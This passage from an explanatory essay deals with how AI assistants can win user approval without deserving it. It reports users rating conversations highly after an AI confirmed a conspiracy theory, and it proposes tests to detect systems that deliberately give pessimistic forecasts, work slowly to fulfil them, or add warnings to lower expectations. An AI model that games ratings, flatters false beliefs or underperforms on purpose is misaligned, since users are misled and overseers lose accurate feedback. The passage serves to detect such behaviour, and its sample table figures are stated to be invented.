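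The ratings depended on whether users recognised the harm. Users gave a much smaller share of thumbs up than average to conversations where they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values, for example by sending their partner a message the AI had written. They gave a larger share than average to conversations where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory the AI had confirmed.

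The low ratings in the first group partly result from the method. The classifiers often identified these cases from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The high ratings in the second group are more informative because they show that a satisfaction metric can count a serious failure as a success. Severe cases seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

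A reward model may not correct the problem. The researchers had one Claude model create 3,600 conversations that could invite disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Another Claude model wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies didn't make the selected ones much more or much less disempowering, so this reward model didn't favour such replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't filter them out either.

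Because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, they would have missed any regret that came later. Asking users again a few weeks later would catch more of it, for the same reason that feedback with hindsight exposed false promises in the shopping experiment. Even then, people who still held the false belief would probably approve. To detect those cases, someone has to check whether the belief is true.

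### Testing for expectation management

Three proposed tests could help show whether a system earns approval by lowering users' expectations. They are based on methods that researchers have used for other purposes.

Developers can compare a system's forecasts with its results, as METR did with people. Before each task, the system predicts how long the task will take and how likely it is to succeed. If it gives each of 200 tasks a 60% chance of success but completes 180 of them, its forecasts are too pessimistic. This could be unintentional, but it would be more suspicious if the forecasts were accurate when no user would see them and pessimistic when a user was about to rate the system.

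A system could also make a padded forecast come true by working slowly. To catch this, developers can give the same tasks to another copy that makes no forecast. If the first copy forecasts an hour and takes an hour, but the second finishes in ten minutes, the first took longer than it needed to, even though its forecast was accurate.

In a second test, the company removes opening warnings such as "This is a difficult one" for a random half of users and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The company needs to measure something besides ratings, because a warning can be useful. The figures in this table are invented.

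| Result | With warning | Without warning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 78% | 72% | The warning raises ratings |
| Users who catch an error, case 1 | 10% | 10% | It doesn't help them check the answer |
| Users who catch an error, case 2 | 30% | 10% | It helps them check the answer |

In case 1 the warning only manages expectations, while in case 2 it makes people more careful, so the higher rating may be deserved. The extra measure matters because the descriptions of a model in Morabito and colleagues' experiment changed both how people worked with it and how they rated it.

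In the third test, new raters judge saved answers after the company has removed warnings, time estimates and earlier drafts, leaving only the finished work. Suppose an update raises users' average rating from 70 to 76, while the new raters give the old version's work 70 and the new version's work 71. Five of the six points then come from something other than the finished work. That could be expectation management, a friendlier manner or a faster reply, so the company would still need the second test to find the cause. New raters may also miss what mattered to the original user, such as whether the letter mentioned the right job.

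### The exposure experiment

None of these methods shows whether using better AI raises people's standards. Chen and colleagues propose testing this by randomly assigning people to use stronger or weaker AI, then showing everyone the same pairs of saved answers. Participants would choose the better answer in each pair and say whether each answer was acceptable. If exposure raises standards, people who used the stronger AI should reject more answers than the other group but prefer the same answer in each pair.

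The experiment would probably have to be long. In the earlier calculation, a baseline that moves 0.5% of the way towards each new answer was consistent with the Arena votes. Such a baseline would move about 10% of the way after 20 answers and 39% after 100. Suppose the two groups' models are 200 rating points apart, and better models account for the whole association of 7.3 percentage points per 100 rating points. The groups' rejection rates would then differ by about 1.4 percentage points after 20 answers and 5.7 after 100.

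With about 17% of answers rejected, researchers would need more than 11,000 independent verdicts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference, but only about 700 for the larger one. A one-afternoon experiment could easily miss the effect even if the theory were right. Participants would also keep using other AI outside the experiment, which would make the groups more alike.

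If some of the saved answers contain known flaws, as Chen and colleagues suggest, participants could mark every error they notice before giving a verdict.

| Result among people who used the stronger AI | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They reject more answers and find more of the errors | They read more closely |
| They reject more answers but find the same errors | Their threshold is higher |
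| They reject no more answers than the other group | Exposure has little effect, or the experiment was too short |

Chen and colleagues also recommend testing people again after a delay. If everyone used the same AI in the meantime, the second test would help separate learning from adaptation, much as Elster separates them using the example of a farm worker who returns from the city.
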